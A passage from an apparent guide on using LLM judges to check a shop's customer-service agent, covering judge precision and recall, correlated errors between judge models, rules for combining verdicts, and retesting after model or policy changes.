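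*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of very low precision. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran 21 judges, each looking for one kind of fault. On 2,482 test cases the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were right, a precision of 0.6%. The company then chose a model for each judge and rewrote many of the rubrics to fail only clear and serious faults. For most of the judges, it also ran the same model three to five times and counted a fail only if every run returned one. These changes cut the number of flags to 88, of which 43 were right, a precision of 49%.

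Changes like these can also make judges miss real faults. If a judge catches a fault 80% of the time and its calls are independent, all five calls will catch it only 33% of the time. Repeated calls tend to agree, so the real loss would be smaller. To check for this, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 examples of severe faults, and the revised judges caught them all. But the examples were deliberately obvious, and one judge was tested on only 12, so its true recall even on obvious faults could be as low as 73.5%.

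The shop should be careful about copying the rubric changes too. Under one of them, a response passes unless the fault dominates it. That makes sense for excessive praise, but the "tomorrow" reply would also pass, because only one of its sentences is false.

### Why a second judge is weak confirmation

Different models tend to make the same mistakes when judging, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence for a verdict than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

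Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, the decision model from their comparison of joint and separate judging. They took the 12 verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong in each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 in all, and checked how three LLM judges had answered the same items. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so 50.3% of the time, given each judge's general tendency to give that answer. More expensive models from the same companies still gave the same wrong answer 94.8% of the time.

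Some of those answers may be reasonable, since 62 of the 72 errors in sets with several human raters were on items where the raters had disagreed. The sample also contains only Jev's most confident errors, so it doesn't show that judges repeat 96% of each other's errors in general.

A larger panel has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking faithfulness. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

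k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those that had divided people most, so the errors are partly a matter of interpretation. But two more sets of questions gave similar results, and the best single model beat the panel on both.

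A second LLM judge is more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for confirming correct ones. At MagicSchool, a second model re-examined 140,000 failing verdicts and did not confirm 94% of them. The disagreement couldn't prove which judge was right, but it showed the company which verdicts to check. Confirming a verdict requires a check that can go wrong in different ways from the judge, such as code or a person.

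### Combining the three verdicts

The shop has to turn three verdicts into one decision about whether to send a reply. Here are four ways to do it:

- An average counts each pass as 1 and each fail as 0. The shop sends the reply if the average is at least 0.6.
- A weighted sum gives faithfulness 0.5, justification 0.3 and responsiveness 0.2. The shop sends the reply if the total is at least 0.75.
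- With mandatory passes, the shop sends the reply only if all three judges pass it.
- With referral, the shop sends the reply if all three pass it and holds it if the faithfulness judge fails it. Any other fail goes to a person.

The weights and thresholds are only examples, but they show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Reply | Average | Weighted sum | Mandatory passes | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
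| Sound | Send (1.00) | Send (1.00) | Send | Send |
| Unfaithful | Send (0.67) | Hold (0.50) | Hold | Hold |
| Unjustified | Send (0.67) | Hold (0.70) | Hold | Refer |
| Unresponsive | Send (0.67) | Send (0.80) | Hold | Refer |

The average gives the three faults equal weight, so two passes make up for any one of them. Raising the threshold above 0.67 would hold all three faulty replies, but would also make the average equivalent to mandatory passes.

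With the weighted sum, the shop can treat an invented date as worse than a missing one. But the reply with no payment date goes out, because 0.80 is above the threshold. A weighted sum can also penalize a fault with a negative weight, as Rao and Callison-Burch allow in their Autorubric software. A penalty large enough to cancel everything else makes the criterion mandatory, and it would be clearer to write the rule that way.

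Requiring a pass from every judge suits the headphones shop best because it doesn't want to send any of the three faulty replies. But this rule also holds back some sound replies. When each of the three judges wrongly fails 5% of sound replies, the rule holds back 5% of them if the judges always make the same mistakes, 14% if their mistakes are independent, and a share in between if their mistakes are partly correlated. The shop should therefore test both the individual judges and the combined rule on labelled runs.

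Referring a reply to a person takes staff time, but it is the best choice when the right response isn't obvious. A person can tell whether the unjustified reply just needs a better reason or the refund itself was a mistake. The missing payment date may not need a person, since the agent could add a sentence and resubmit the reply to the judges.

For reports, the shop should keep the three pass rates separate and add the share of replies that pass all three judges, which hamel.dev calls the "pass all" rate. This share can't be calculated from the separate rates. If 94, 97 and 90 of 100 replies pass the three judges, anywhere from 81 to 90 could pass all of them. hamel.dev warns against complicated weighted scores because no one can tell from a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 what improved for users.

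#### Verdicts that are neither pass nor fail

A scoring rule also has to do something with a "cannot assess". Suppose the faithfulness judge returns it for the sound reply because the policy text is missing from its prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch's software offers several treatments, and with the weights above they lead to different decisions:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Weighted score | Decision |
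|---|---|---|
| Leave the criterion out | 1.00 | Send |
| Give half credit | 0.75 | Send |
| Give no credit | 0.50 | Hold |

Leaving it out gives the reply a perfect score even though nobody has checked its most important property. The "tomorrow" reply would get the same perfect score if its policy text were missing. It's better to keep these verdicts out of the arithmetic and give each one its own action:

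| Verdict | What to do with the reply |
|---|---|
| Cannot assess | Supply the missing material and judge again. If it can't be found, refer the reply to a person. |
| Policy unclear | Refer it to whoever is responsible for the policy. |
| No reason given | Send it if it accepts the return and the other judges pass it. Hold it if it refuses. |
| Declined with a reason | Send it if the other judges pass it and the reason is a rule or a necessary question. Refer it if a tool failed. |

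The last row covers the agent that writes, "The search failed, so I have no answer." The shop should count this reply separately from those that answered the question.

#### Criteria that depend on each other

The justification judge assumes that the stated reasons are true, so its pass means little if the faithfulness judge rejects one of them. Suppose a customer's headphones arrived 50 days ago, and the agent accepts the return because "they arrived last week". The justification judge passes the reply because that reason would be enough if it were true. Code should cancel the pass when one of the reasons is unsupported.

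Faithfulness and responsiveness can also conflict, since an agent can avoid inventing payment dates by never mentioning them. The shop should therefore consider the two rates together.

Overlapping criteria count the same fault twice. If the shop added "Is the payment date correct?", the "tomorrow" reply would fail both that and the faithfulness criterion. This would lower an average or a weighted sum twice, but it wouldn't change the result under a rule with mandatory passes. Two criteria that nearly always fail together on labelled runs probably measure the same thing, and the shop can drop one. The judge may also make criteria fail together, as the halo audit showed, so it's best to look for this pattern in the human labels.

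#### Making sure the rule works

A rule has no effect if the software doesn't use the verdicts. In 220 conversations with the ordering agent that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the quality gate failed none of them. This was because the gate didn't read the judge's scores and checked only whether the agent had crashed, given no response or broken a fixed rule. The rubric was also missing categories. The judge had filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents under "brand voice".

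The shop can check for this by putting the three faulty headphones replies through the whole system and making sure that it holds or refers each one.

### Testing again after a change

A judge's test results apply to one model, one prompt and one kind of run. What the shop needs to redo depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, settings or prompt format | Run the judge on the stored labelled runs again |
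| The meaning of the criterion, or the policy | Relabel the affected runs, then test the judge |
| The agent's model, prompt or tools | Label new runs from the new agent, then test the judge |

A change of judge takes the least work of these to check, because the old labels are still valid. The judge can also change without warning. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Rohlfs and colleagues confirmed that the product hadn't become worse, but the investigation took staff time. The shop should use a dated version of the model if the supplier offers one, and rerun the labelled set before moving to another version.

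Changing the agent is harder, because labels on the old agent's replies may not show how well the judge assesses the new agent's. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at assessing its answers. When the correction used the same judge error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. A method that used labels from each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Both judges were weak on these questions, so these errors would probably be smaller with a better judge.

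Before comparing two versions of its agent, the shop should therefore label runs from both and check whether the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are similar for each version. If they aren't, it should use each version's own labels to correct that version's fault rate.

Faults can also change while the agent and the judge stay the same, for example when customers start asking about a new product. hamel.dev recommends reading 10 to 20 runs a week, focusing on unusual ones, and at least 100 new runs after a major change. Some of the runs should be chosen at random, because a search for known faults will miss new kinds.
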